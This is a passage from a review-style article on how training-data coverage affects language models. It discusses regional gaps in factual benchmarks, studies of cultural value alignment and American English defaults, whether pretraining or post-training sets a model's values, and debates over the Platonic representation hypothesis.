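Two more recent tests measure how well models recall facts about a period and how well they write as people did then. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that models answered French trivia about history better than trivia about the years since 2000. Old events that still appear in quizzes are famous, whereas recent trivia includes many things that people will soon forget. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only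 on historical text were best at assigning high probabilities to fitting answers, but commercial models were better at writing their own answers, though none was fully convincing.

### Where the answer key is thin

The reference answers used to score models are often less reliable for poorer countries. Moayeri and colleagues averaged three years of World Bank data because in any single year many countries lacked a figure. Afolabi and colleagues dropped African statistics that were missing or ambiguous, and chose one source for each indicator because official sources disagree. A model that had learned a credible figure from another source would be marked wrong, so these disagreements probably make models look worse on poor countries than they are.

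Missing data can also make models look better. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) found that four models were more accurate about the Global South than about rich countries. The better of its two explanations is that the hardest questions, such as how much computing power went into training AI models, had verified answers almost only for a few rich countries, so poorer countries faced an easier test. The paper also argues that its scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 percent of the true value, favours small numbers. Its example does not show this, because it compares an error of about 9 percent (40 for a true value of 44) with one of 20 percent (12,000 for 15,000).

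### Benchmarks that share the skew

A model can have a high average score and still do poorly on some regions, or on rare facts. In *ListQA* (2026), which tests how well models recall lists of facts, models did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Those errors barely affect the overall score because 78 percent of the questions concern North America.

Counting questions by country can hide some of the skew. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Islam Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. It has 128 questions about Colombia, which makes Latin America look well represented, but 117 of them are about when a municipality was founded, and one contributor wrote them all. Without the Colombian questions, only 5.4 percent of the set is about the Global South.

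Zahra and colleagues claim that every question in SimpleQA can be verified only in English archives. Their own scoring contradicts this, because they gave every question the middle score, which means that the main sources are in English but alternatives exist. A founding date in Antioquia, Colombia, is presumably easier to check in Spanish than in English.

Their second audit concerned Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In a sample of 600 conversations, 76.3 percent of the prompts were in English, compared with an estimated 25.9 percent of internet users. A model could therefore rise in the rankings by pleasing English speakers, even if it got worse in Hindi. The comparison somewhat overstates how far the voters differ from other users, because many non-native speakers write to chatbots in English. Votes also do not measure knowledge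 directly, since a voter may prefer a confident wrong answer.

These faults mostly hide regional gaps, but tests can also exaggerate a gap if they change several things at once. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026), a review of five history benchmarks, reports that scores drop sharply from Western to global topics, from multiple-choice to open questions, and from questions that models may have seen in training to ones they have not. With only five benchmarks, it is hard to tell how much of the drop is due to geography.

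### Choosing a standard

Almost any model falls short of perfect knowledge, as does any person. Few Nigerians could give their country's fertility rate to one decimal place from memory, so a model that answers 28 percent of such questions correctly may do better than most Nigerians would. The model would still be a poor substitute for a statistician in Abuja, who would look the figure up.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It tested models on Chinese history and the imperial examinations, and compared them with around 20 history professors and doctoral students, some working from memory and some with reference works. The best models were competitive at historical reasoning and at writing policy essays, but far behind the historians with reference works at explaining terms and answering factual questions. A fair comparison with those historians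 would use a model that can also search.

The right standard for judging a model's answers depends on who would otherwise give them. For a student revising for an exam, the standard may be other students. *Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) uses this standard when it compares models with the people who sat Poland's school-leaving exam in history. For a health ministry planning clinics, the standard is a local expert with the latest survey. A model could match students in every country and still fall short of local experts in all of them.

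None of these standards alone shows whether thin coverage caused a gap. Researchers also need to know how hard the questions are for people who have had an equal chance to learn the answers. They could give the 100 questions in *NaijaFacts* to Nigerian and British health statisticians, with each group answering from memory about its own country. If the two groups did equally well, harder questions could not explain why models do so much worse on Nigeria.

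## Cultural values and defaults in model outputs

Researchers can check a model's figure for Nigeria's fertility rate against a correct answer, but not its view on whether divorce is justifiable. To study a model's values, they therefore compare its answers with those of people in different countries. Many use the World Values Survey, which polls large samples of adults in 120 countries and territories on subjects such as religion, trust, family and politics. If a model's answers resemble those of a few countries, the obvious explanation under the coverage argument is that those countries supplied most of the text.

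### Placing a model on a map of values

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models. The questions, on matters such as trust, national pride, abortion and the importance of God, are the basis of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a standard chart of national values. A method called principal component analysis finds the two weighted sums of the answers that best capture the differences between countries. The horizontal position (x) runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and environmental protection. The vertical position (y) runs from traditional to secular values. The same weights turn a model's answers into a position on the map, and its distance from a country is

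d = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²)

Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being" and, for all but the oldest model, averaged the results over ten wordings of that instruction. Of 107 countries and territories, GPT-4o's answers were closest to those of Finland (distance 0.20) and Andorra (0.21) and furthest from those of Jordan (4.10). All five models' answers leaned towards self-expression but varied in how secular they were. The researchers suggested three possible causes for the shared lean: the English prompts, the skewed corpus and the values of American developers.

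Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, used much more of the survey. They collected 1,000 answers per question from an OpenAI model and compared them, across 262 variables, with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, while Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers tended to resemble those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries.

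Resemblance also correlated with the share of people who use the internet (0.69), as expected from the coverage argument, but it correlated more strongly with national income (0.85). Income, internet use and values tend to vary together, so these correlations cannot show which of them explains the resemblance.

In a separate test that didn't ask for opinions, Atari and colleagues asked the model which two of three things, such as shampoo, hair and a beard, belong together. Some people pair hair with a beard because both are kinds of hair, while others pair hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. The model's choices were most like those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

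The Western lean has also appeared in newer models and those from other developers. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the ten-question test on twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several from China. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half.

### How far the answers depend on the question

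A model's measured position may depend as much on how the questions are presented as on the model itself. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions and varied only the presentation, by reversing the order of the options or having the model reply with an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data.

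Less direct questions had the same problem. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist, and then asked models which version they preferred. Requiring the models to give reasons first significantly changed their preferences on three of six cultural dimensions.

Khan and colleagues' most striking example concerns an earlier finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o valued American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. The earlier study forced the model to choose. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time, which shows that the ranking depended on the format of the question. The model may still have a lean, since it may have learned in post-training to answer neutrally.

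Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise in their test by adding the spread of each model's answers to a question across repeated runs to the spread across 30 wordings of the instructions. This noise exceeded the spread between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Changing the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, more than half the distance between GPT-4o and Jordan.

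That ratio compares noise with the differences between models, not the differences between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Western answer, the ratio could be very large even though the lean was obvious. Rewording the instructions did not remove the lean, since friendlier and more combative versions both moved the models, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values. The ten-question map therefore seems good enough to show that models lean towards Western values, but not to show that one model is closer to Finland and another to the Netherlands.

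Models' internal representations provide another response to Khan and colleagues. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how similarly models represent 43 countries internally with how similarly people in those countries answer the World Values Survey. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, while geographical distance alone gave 0.25. Models have evidently learned something real about cultural differences. This evidence does not depend on the order of answer options, but it does not show whose values a model expresses by default.

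### Naming a country or changing the language

A model with a Western default may still be able to predict how people elsewhere would answer. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as a person born and living in a given country, its average distance from the 107 countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), however, found that models' portrayals of different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, unlike the real survey results.

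In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of introducing a country, using 101 survey questions and 13 countries. They first asked models each question in English without naming a country, and measured how far the answers were from those of people in each country, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average distance was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer each change brought the models to people's answers. Negative numbers mean the change moved them further away.

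| Model | Local language only | User is from the country | Answer as a person from there | Predict a person's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 to predict survey responses reduced its distance from the actual responses by about a fifth. Even perfect predictions would leave a gap, because a single answer cannot match a divided population. If 60 percent of people say yes and 40 percent say no, a model that answers yes is 0.4 away. In three of the four models, prediction reduced the distance most for Jordan, so those models' default answers had not reflected everything they had learned about Jordanians. They may have learned some of it from the survey's published results.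 Predictions improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and remained poor on trust in institutions and on democracy.

Khan and colleagues were more pessimistic about such prompts. Even after software had optimised the wording, models' answers to the opinion questions were on average 1.94 times as far from people's answers as people in different countries were from one another. Part of that gap may arise because national averages can fall between the answer options, while a model has to pick one. Tao and colleagues' better results for countries such as Jordan may also be partly due to the map, which reduces ten answers to two numbers, so errors can cancel out.

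The first column of the table gives little support to the idea that multilingual models adapt to their users. Using the local language changed the answers, but in three of the four models it moved them slightly further from local opinion. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found much the same when they asked gpt-4o-mini, in the surveys' languages, whether various acts are ever justifiable. Its answers varied by language but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

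On abortion, divorce and similar personal matters, the model's answers for all countries clustered around typical Western answers. The paper also describes the model as stricter on these matters than people outside the West. This is hard to reconcile with the clustering, since Western publics are generally more permissive.

### American English, from corpus to output

Spelling is much easier to measure than values. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms that differ in spelling or vocabulary, and looked for them at each stage of building a model.

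In six pretraining corpora, the average American share of paired spellings ranged from 73 percent in Wikipedia to 87 percent in a collection of books. For vocabulary, it ranged from 61 to 75 percent. American forms also led in all 21 post-training datasets, making up 76 percent of the 28.9 million matches overall and 81 percent of those in preference and safety data.

The next stage is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Eight of nine tokenizers needed about 3 to 5 percent more tokens for British spellings than for American ones, and all nine needed 13 to 19 percent more for British vocabulary. Some of the difference comes from word length rather than training data, because British spellings such as "colour" and "travelled" are often longer. Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. StableLM-2, developed in Britain, splits all the paired British and American words exactly as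 GPT-4 does.

Nayeem and Rafiei then gave ten models pairs of sentences that differed only in the regional form and had the same number of tokens, and calculated the average pretraining penalty per token for each sentence. The British version had the higher penalty in every model. Five of the models were *base models*, which have had only pretraining, and the other five were post-trained versions of them. Each post-trained model had a larger gap than its base model.

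Finally, they had ten models answer general questions in about 50 words. A program that compares how often phrases appear in American and British books classed 66 to 79 percent of the answers as American. Asking for British English lowered the American share of GPT-4o's answers to encyclopedic questions from 79 to 45 percent, but StableLM-2's share fell only from 74 to 70 percent.

The same program had classed 72 to 80 percent of the text in the six corpora as American, so the models' default is close to the share in their training data, with little sign of mode amplification. Whether American English is over-represented depends on which countries are counted. The United States has about five times as many people as Britain, so an American share of 83 percent would be proportional if only those two counted. The argument that the corpora are skewed depends on including India, Nigeria and the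 many other countries whose schools, newspapers and courts follow British conventions.

### One plot for 236 countries

When a prompt does name a country, the model may change little besides the setting. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) asked gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". The stories had the expected local symbols, such as fjords for Norway and olive trees for both Israel and Palestine. But the great majority followed one plot, in which someone in a small town or village solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event.

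In the American stories, the heroine has often come home from a stressful job in the city. In a Ghanaian story, young people absorbed in their smartphones have forgotten the old dances, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches them. Some Indian heroines leave their village to get an education, but many come back.

Rettberg and Wigers tested whether a model trained largely on American text imposes American plots on stories about other countries. The model's stories are clearly uniform, but American fiction is unlikely to be the source of all that uniformity. American novels and films are full of crime, war and love affairs, whereas the model's stories play down conflict and contain almost no romance. Post-training that rewards inoffensive answers would explain this better. Repeating one short prompt probably also made the stories more alike than those users get with more detailed requests.

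Image generators could have similar defaults, such as producing an American house when asked for "a house". The caption counts for image datasets cannot confirm this, partly because developers may tune the generators after pretraining.

### Whether coverage or post-training sets the values

If training-data coverage determines a model's values, the base model should already have them, and models pretrained on similar text should share them regardless of who did the post-training. If post-training determines them instead, the same base model should acquire different values when it is trained on different example answers. Some of the model's answers might then not be typical of any country, because they reflect how a developer wants an assistant to behave.

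The best evidence that values start in pretraining comes from research on political opinions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. The table shows the results for OLMo 3, an open model whose developers published both its pretraining and post-training data.

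| Data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining corpus | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Late pretraining corpus | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Post-training, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Post-training, preferred and rejected answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions that documents and models took on eight issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. The OLMo 3 base model already leaned the same way as the later versions, though less consistently. Its positions across the issues correlated at 0.92 with those in the main pretraining corpus. After training on example answers, the model's correlation with that data was 0.96.

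These correlations cannot separate the two explanations, because all the datasets leaned the same way on all eight issues. A model's answers could correlate strongly with a dataset it had never seen. The base model's answers are more useful evidence, because that model had not yet been post-trained. They suggest that pretraining set the direction of the model's positions and post-training made them firmer.

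Experiments show that post-training can substantially change the values a model expresses. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same base models on two sets of example answers. WildChat contained real conversations with GPT-3.5, whose answers were often neutral. Training on it raised the probability that a small Llama 3 model would give a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on the other set, Alpaca, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of an answer supporting immigration by 15. Pretraining cannot explain the difference, because both versions began as the same model. Later training on preferred and rejected answers changed little, since the two kinds of answer usually expressed similar values.

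Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, chose survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and trained base models on rewordings of them. They varied the share of examples with the Democratic answer from none to all. Depending on the mix, Llama 3.1 8B gave the Democratic answer to between 0 and 99 percent of the questions where its answer matched either party's. The models also exaggerated the majority in their examples, even when the researchers measured the full probabilities instead of only the top answer, so text-generation settings cannot be the whole cause of this amplification.

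Those examples were all opinion questions, whereas only about 2.5 percent of the documents in OLMo 3's post-training data were politically engaged. The models' opinions changed less on questions that the examples did not cover. The experiment shows how far post-training can move a model's opinions, but it does not measure the usual effect of commercial post-training.

Comparisons of published models suggest that the effect of post-training varies between models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) represented each model's values as vectors and compared their direction before and after post-training. The direction changed by less than 7 degrees in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but by more than 80 degrees in two Llama 3.2 models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that post-training made Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, more willing to put personal preferences above social norms, but made DeepSeek and Mistral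 less willing. Such different results would be surprising if post-training only brought out what was already in the corpus.

The developer's country is a less reliable guide. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debating website. On six dimensions of national culture, the two pairs differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people do. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. Switching between English and Chinese made little difference, unlike in the studies of government-friendly answers.

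However, the main comparison kept only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed, which makes the contrast look larger. Nguyen and Ahmad tested mostly smaller models, using questions in English. The four Chinese models averaged 2.8 on the self-expression axis, and the five American ones averaged 3.0. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both made by OpenAI, were 3.05 units apart on the map.

Nguyen and Ahmad doubt the training-data explanation partly because of AceGPT, a model trained further on Arabic text. It refused to answer about national pride, and when they filled in a middle value, its results placed it near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and relies on an answer the model didn't give. AceGPT is also a poor test of what a different pretraining corpus would do, since its developers added the Arabic text after pretraining.

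Some model answers match no country's. Vicario and colleagues found that gpt-4o-mini condemned tax cheating, fare dodging and bribery almost without exception in every language, and more strongly than people do in most countries. A corpus dominated by Western writing should produce roughly Western answers, so the extra strictness needs another explanation. Post-training for good behaviour is a natural one, although people may also condemn bribery more firmly in print than they do to an interviewer.

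Post-training can also spread values from one model to another. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the answers of their opinionated models, and the smaller models acquired the same preferences, even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A Chinese or Arabic developer who trains a model on an American model's answers could therefore import some of the American model's values, and counting the languages in the training data would not reveal this.

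## What models can infer beyond their data

A corpus can contain the evidence for a fact that appears in none of its documents. For example, anyone can calculate the 499,500 distances between a thousand cities from 2,000 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each city. A model that must predict the distances in travel guides might therefore do better by learning something like a map than by memorising a long list. The best case against the coverage argument is that, more generally, a model can lower its training penalty by modelling whatever produced the text, so it may end up with a fuller picture of the world than its corpus presents.

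### A map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map inside Llama 2. They fed it the names of 39,585 places and recorded its *activations*, the numbers a model computes on the way to a prediction, at the last token of each name. They then fitted a *probe*, a formula that estimates latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the activations. If A holds the activations and Y the true coordinates, the probe uses the weights W that minimise

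‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the error, and the second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise places. For places left out of the fitting, the probe's estimates from the largest model explained 91 percent of the variation in coordinates. A more flexible probe reached only 93 percent, so the information was in a simple form.

The probe itself could have supplied some of the geography. If the activations only marked each place as French or Peruvian, the probe could learn where France and Peru are and put every place in the middle of its country. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the omitted countries, compared with 0.5 for random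 guesses. The probe put those countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right location, which Gurnee and Tegmark regard as weak evidence for a map.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis using static word vectors instead of a language model. Each vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation in position. Vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 79 percent, compared with about 90 percent for a smaller Llama 2 on the same places. Knowing only each place's country would give 96 or 97 percent. Llama 2's advantage came mostly from choosing the right country, and within countries every method ordered places poorly. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent, every method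 did worse than guessing the average position.

These results weaken the claim that Llama 2 contains a map, but support the idea that text contains geographic information nobody set out to record. In the word vectors, for example, names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places were closer to the names of American universities.

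The places in this test were also well covered, because each had a Wikipedia article with at least 5,000 views over three years. Gurnee and Tegmark ran a second test on nearly 20,000 locations within New York City, many of them obscure. The largest model's estimates accounted for only 36 percent of the variation in that test. A model's ability to infer what a corpus leaves out may therefore depend on how well the corpus covers the subject.

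### A city that no document names

Many Wikipedia articles give coordinates, so Llama 2 may have learned some positions directly. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) avoided this problem by replacing the names of five cities, including Paris and Lagos, with labels such as "City 50337". The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on slightly inaccurate distances and directions from each hidden city to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one, and three circles usually meet at a single point.

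None of the training examples identified a hidden city. But when asked which country City 50337 was in or what people eat there, the model gave the right answer more often than it gave that answer for the other hidden cities. When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the examples in a prompt and did not let the model reason step by step, it essentially failed. It had therefore probably inferred which cities they were during training.

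This is good evidence that a model can combine clues from separate documents. But the model had about 5,000 examples per city and had already learned a great deal about Paris. A corpus seldom has so many consistent clues about a place it barely covers. The ability was also unreliable for more complicated patterns. Even when a model has inferred something, it may fail to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that even leading reasoning models could not fully solve a task that required them to apply a structure they had learned from a prompt.

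### Borrowing from other languages

When a language has little text, cross-lingual transfer can fill some of the gaps. According to *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), a sentence and its translation produce the most similar activations in a multilingual model's middle layers. The layers near the input and output are more specific to each language. A model can therefore recall a fact in Javanese that it learned from English text if the Javanese words produce the same representation in those middle layers. Shared names, numerals and translated documents probably help make that connection.

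*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training a model on one language improves its ability in another, using 774 training experiments and 1,444 language pairs. Languages share the limited capacity of a fixed-size model, so adding more can make it worse at the ones it has. The paper also estimated how much a developer must enlarge the model and its data to avoid this.

Transfer between languages is incomplete, which may be why leading models answered the local questions in *INCLUDE-2.0* better in the original language than in English. Transfer cannot supply a fact that nobody has written down in any language. It may also carry over wrong assumptions. For example, a model trained on little Javanese text about weddings could describe an American wedding in fluent Javanese.

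### Views that a model knows but seldom gives

A model's default answer is a poor guide to what it has learned about a minority. When a prompt does not reveal who is speaking, the model's answer mixes the views of everyone who might be:

P(answer) = Σ P(group | prompt) × P(answer | group)

In the earlier example of two regions, this gives 10/11 × 0.3 + 1/11 × 0.7, or 34 percent in favour. If a prompt makes it 90 percent likely that the speaker comes from B, the share becomes 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 66 percent. The prompt changes the weights but leaves what the model has learned about B unchanged.

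*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues further trained a model to give bird names from the nineteenth century. The model then began to act more generally as if it came from that century. It must have learned the period's manners and opinions earlier, because a list of birds could hardly have taught it those.

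Some skewed defaults should therefore be easy to correct. For example, GPT-4o's survey answers moved close to those of Jordanians when it was told to answer as a Jordanian. But if outsiders wrote most of the text about a community, asking a model for the community's view may produce the outsiders' idea of that view.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues make the broader claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more varied data. A model trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should therefore come to organise the same things in the same way. Huh and colleagues argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that can do more tasks have less room to differ. They also expect larger models to be better at finding the best representation and more likely to settle on simple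 ones.

The activations of two models cannot be compared directly, because the same position in each list of numbers means something different, so Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each captioned picture in a set, they found the *k* pictures that the vision model represents most similarly, and the *k* captions that the language model represents most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over the set. The table shows an invented example with five pictures and *k* = 2.

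| Picture | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Shared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Husky | wolf, poodle | poodle, cat | 1 of 2 |
| Wolf | husky, cat | husky, cat | 2 of 2 |
| Cat | poodle, wolf | poodle, husky | 1 of 2 |
| Poodle | cat, husky | cat, husky | 2 of 2 |
| Lorry | husky, wolf | cat, poodle | 0 of 2 |

The models share 6 of 10 neighbours, a score of 0.6. Two unrelated models would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of pictures. Here that is 2/4, or 0.5, so 0.6 is barely better than chance. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

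### Different views of the same events

The mathematical argument for the hypothesis assumes an idealised world of separate events. Each event produces exactly one observation in a given medium, such as a picture or a sentence, and each observation comes from exactly one event. Certain learning methods then make two things similar in proportion to their *pointwise mutual information*,

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

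which is high when a and b occur together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. With one-to-one views, pictures and sentences have the same PMI as the events themselves, so both kinds of model reach the same representation. As a check on real data, Huh and colleagues compared colours that appear together in photographs with colour words that appear together in text. Both roughly reproduced the similarities between colours that people see.

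This argument weakens the coverage argument more than it may seem to. Suppose a corpus contained only a tenth as much text about Kenya as it should, but in the right proportions. The PMI values for Kenyan things that mostly occur with one another would all shift by about the same amount, so the model could still learn which of them are most alike. Under-representation would do little harm as long as enough text remained.

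The one-to-one assumption fails for text, because some events are never written about and a sentence such as "we had a lovely wedding" fits millions of different events. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) also objects that the assumption makes the statistics identical in every medium from the start. Huh and colleagues accept that their proof does not cover records that lose information, and suggest that the information the two media share would then limit agreement. They also expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, not to remove them, which is close to what the coverage argument predicts.

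### Whether the agreement survives closer tests

In the invented example, the lorry's nearest neighbours were animals because the set had no other vehicles. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 pictures are also too few to test fine distinctions. In a larger set, vision and language models may make reasonable but different matches. A vision model may match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption with one about the same make.

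For one pair of models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pictures to 0.008 with 15 million. The chance level also fell, and 0.008 is still about 12,000 times that level. But two models with the same representation would agree at any level of detail. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged sets. When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow to 1 percent of the set, agreement between vision and language models held steady. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

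They also tested pictures and texts that do not pair one to one, by adding up to 11 captions for each picture or 12 generated pictures for each caption. Agreement fell again, but this shows a weakness in the measure as much as in the hypothesis, because a picture's nearest neighbour may be another picture of the same caption, for which the language model has no matching text.

Their experiment with longer captions is better evidence of a real limit. Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, so adding detail should increase agreement between language and vision models. It did, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and was still lower than between two vision models. Newer language models, ranked by Koepke and colleagues on reasoning and knowledge tests, did not continue the original trend either.

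Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. Wide layers produce more chance similarity, and deep models offer more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and used the results to set a threshold τ for chance agreement. The calibrated score is

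(observed score − τ) / (maximum score − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

Most signs of global convergence disappeared. For one common measure, which compares all the similarities in the set at once, the correlation between agreement and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When the measure was shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose that models converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. However, their test used only 1,024 pictures, so by Koepke and colleagues' reasoning even these "local" neighbourhoods are rather broad.

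In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. The neighbour test measures only which items are related, while the global measures also depend on how far apart they are. To separate the two, the researchers used the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every item in a set. Models' trees overlapped more as the models improved, even after calibration. Agreement weakened at both local and global scales when the researchers also required the lengths of the links to match. On this evidence, relationships converge at both scales, but distances converge much less.

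A month later, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) re-examined all four studies in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared. The tree test therefore mostly repeats the neighbour test with *k* = 1. Shi and colleagues also found that the loss of global convergence can come from calibrating the best match over all layers. When they compared language models at a fixed layer, the upward trend remained. They attribute at least part of the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores to the finer comparisons that a larger set requires, and consider global convergence an open question.

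Even if researchers agreed on how to measure convergence, they would still need to find out whether it extends to subjects that the training data covers poorly. A score averaged over Wikipedia pictures could rise steadily while agreement about rarely photographed places stayed poor.

### A shared world or shared data

Models can agree because they learned about the same world or because they learned from the same record. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains that models trained on the same data might just be learning its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different data is more convincing, especially if one learned from text and the other from images. But different corpora often contain much the same material. Kandpal and colleagues found that facts ranked in nearly the same order of frequency in five corpora built by different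 teams. Alexei Efros, who worked on *Back into Plato's Cave*, told Quanta that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in the original test contained very similar information by design.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the similarities between most of the models it tested seemed to reflect shared training-data statistics more than a universal abstraction. It compares only a few models and leaves the question open.

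Scientific models provide some of the better evidence that different models can learn similar representations of the world. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data* reports that researchers at MIT found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins in 59 models, although some receive chemical formulas as text and others the positions of atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models of how atoms interact. Chemistry is a favourable case because elements such as carbon behave the same way everywhere. These results give little reason to expect convergence on culture, including wedding customs, which vary from place to place.

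One way to distinguish between the explanations is to train models on corpora with no documents or translations in common. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) takes a step toward this by examining whether models that each learned a single language arrive at the same representations. But separate corpora can still share a bias, because people in many languages leave the obvious unsaid. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects more generally that similarity between models does not establish what their representations are about.

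A better test would use a question on which the corpus is known to be wrong. It would show whether larger models move towards the truth, by inferring beyond their data, or towards the error, by fitting the data more closely. The existing evidence is mixed. Larger models came closer to people's judgements of everyday colours, even though text often mentions green bananas, but the models that Guilbeault and colleagues examined linked women with youth, contrary to the census. Researchers could also train two models on corpora with opposite errors and check whether the models still grew more alike as they got larger.

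### What a model can work out and what it cannot

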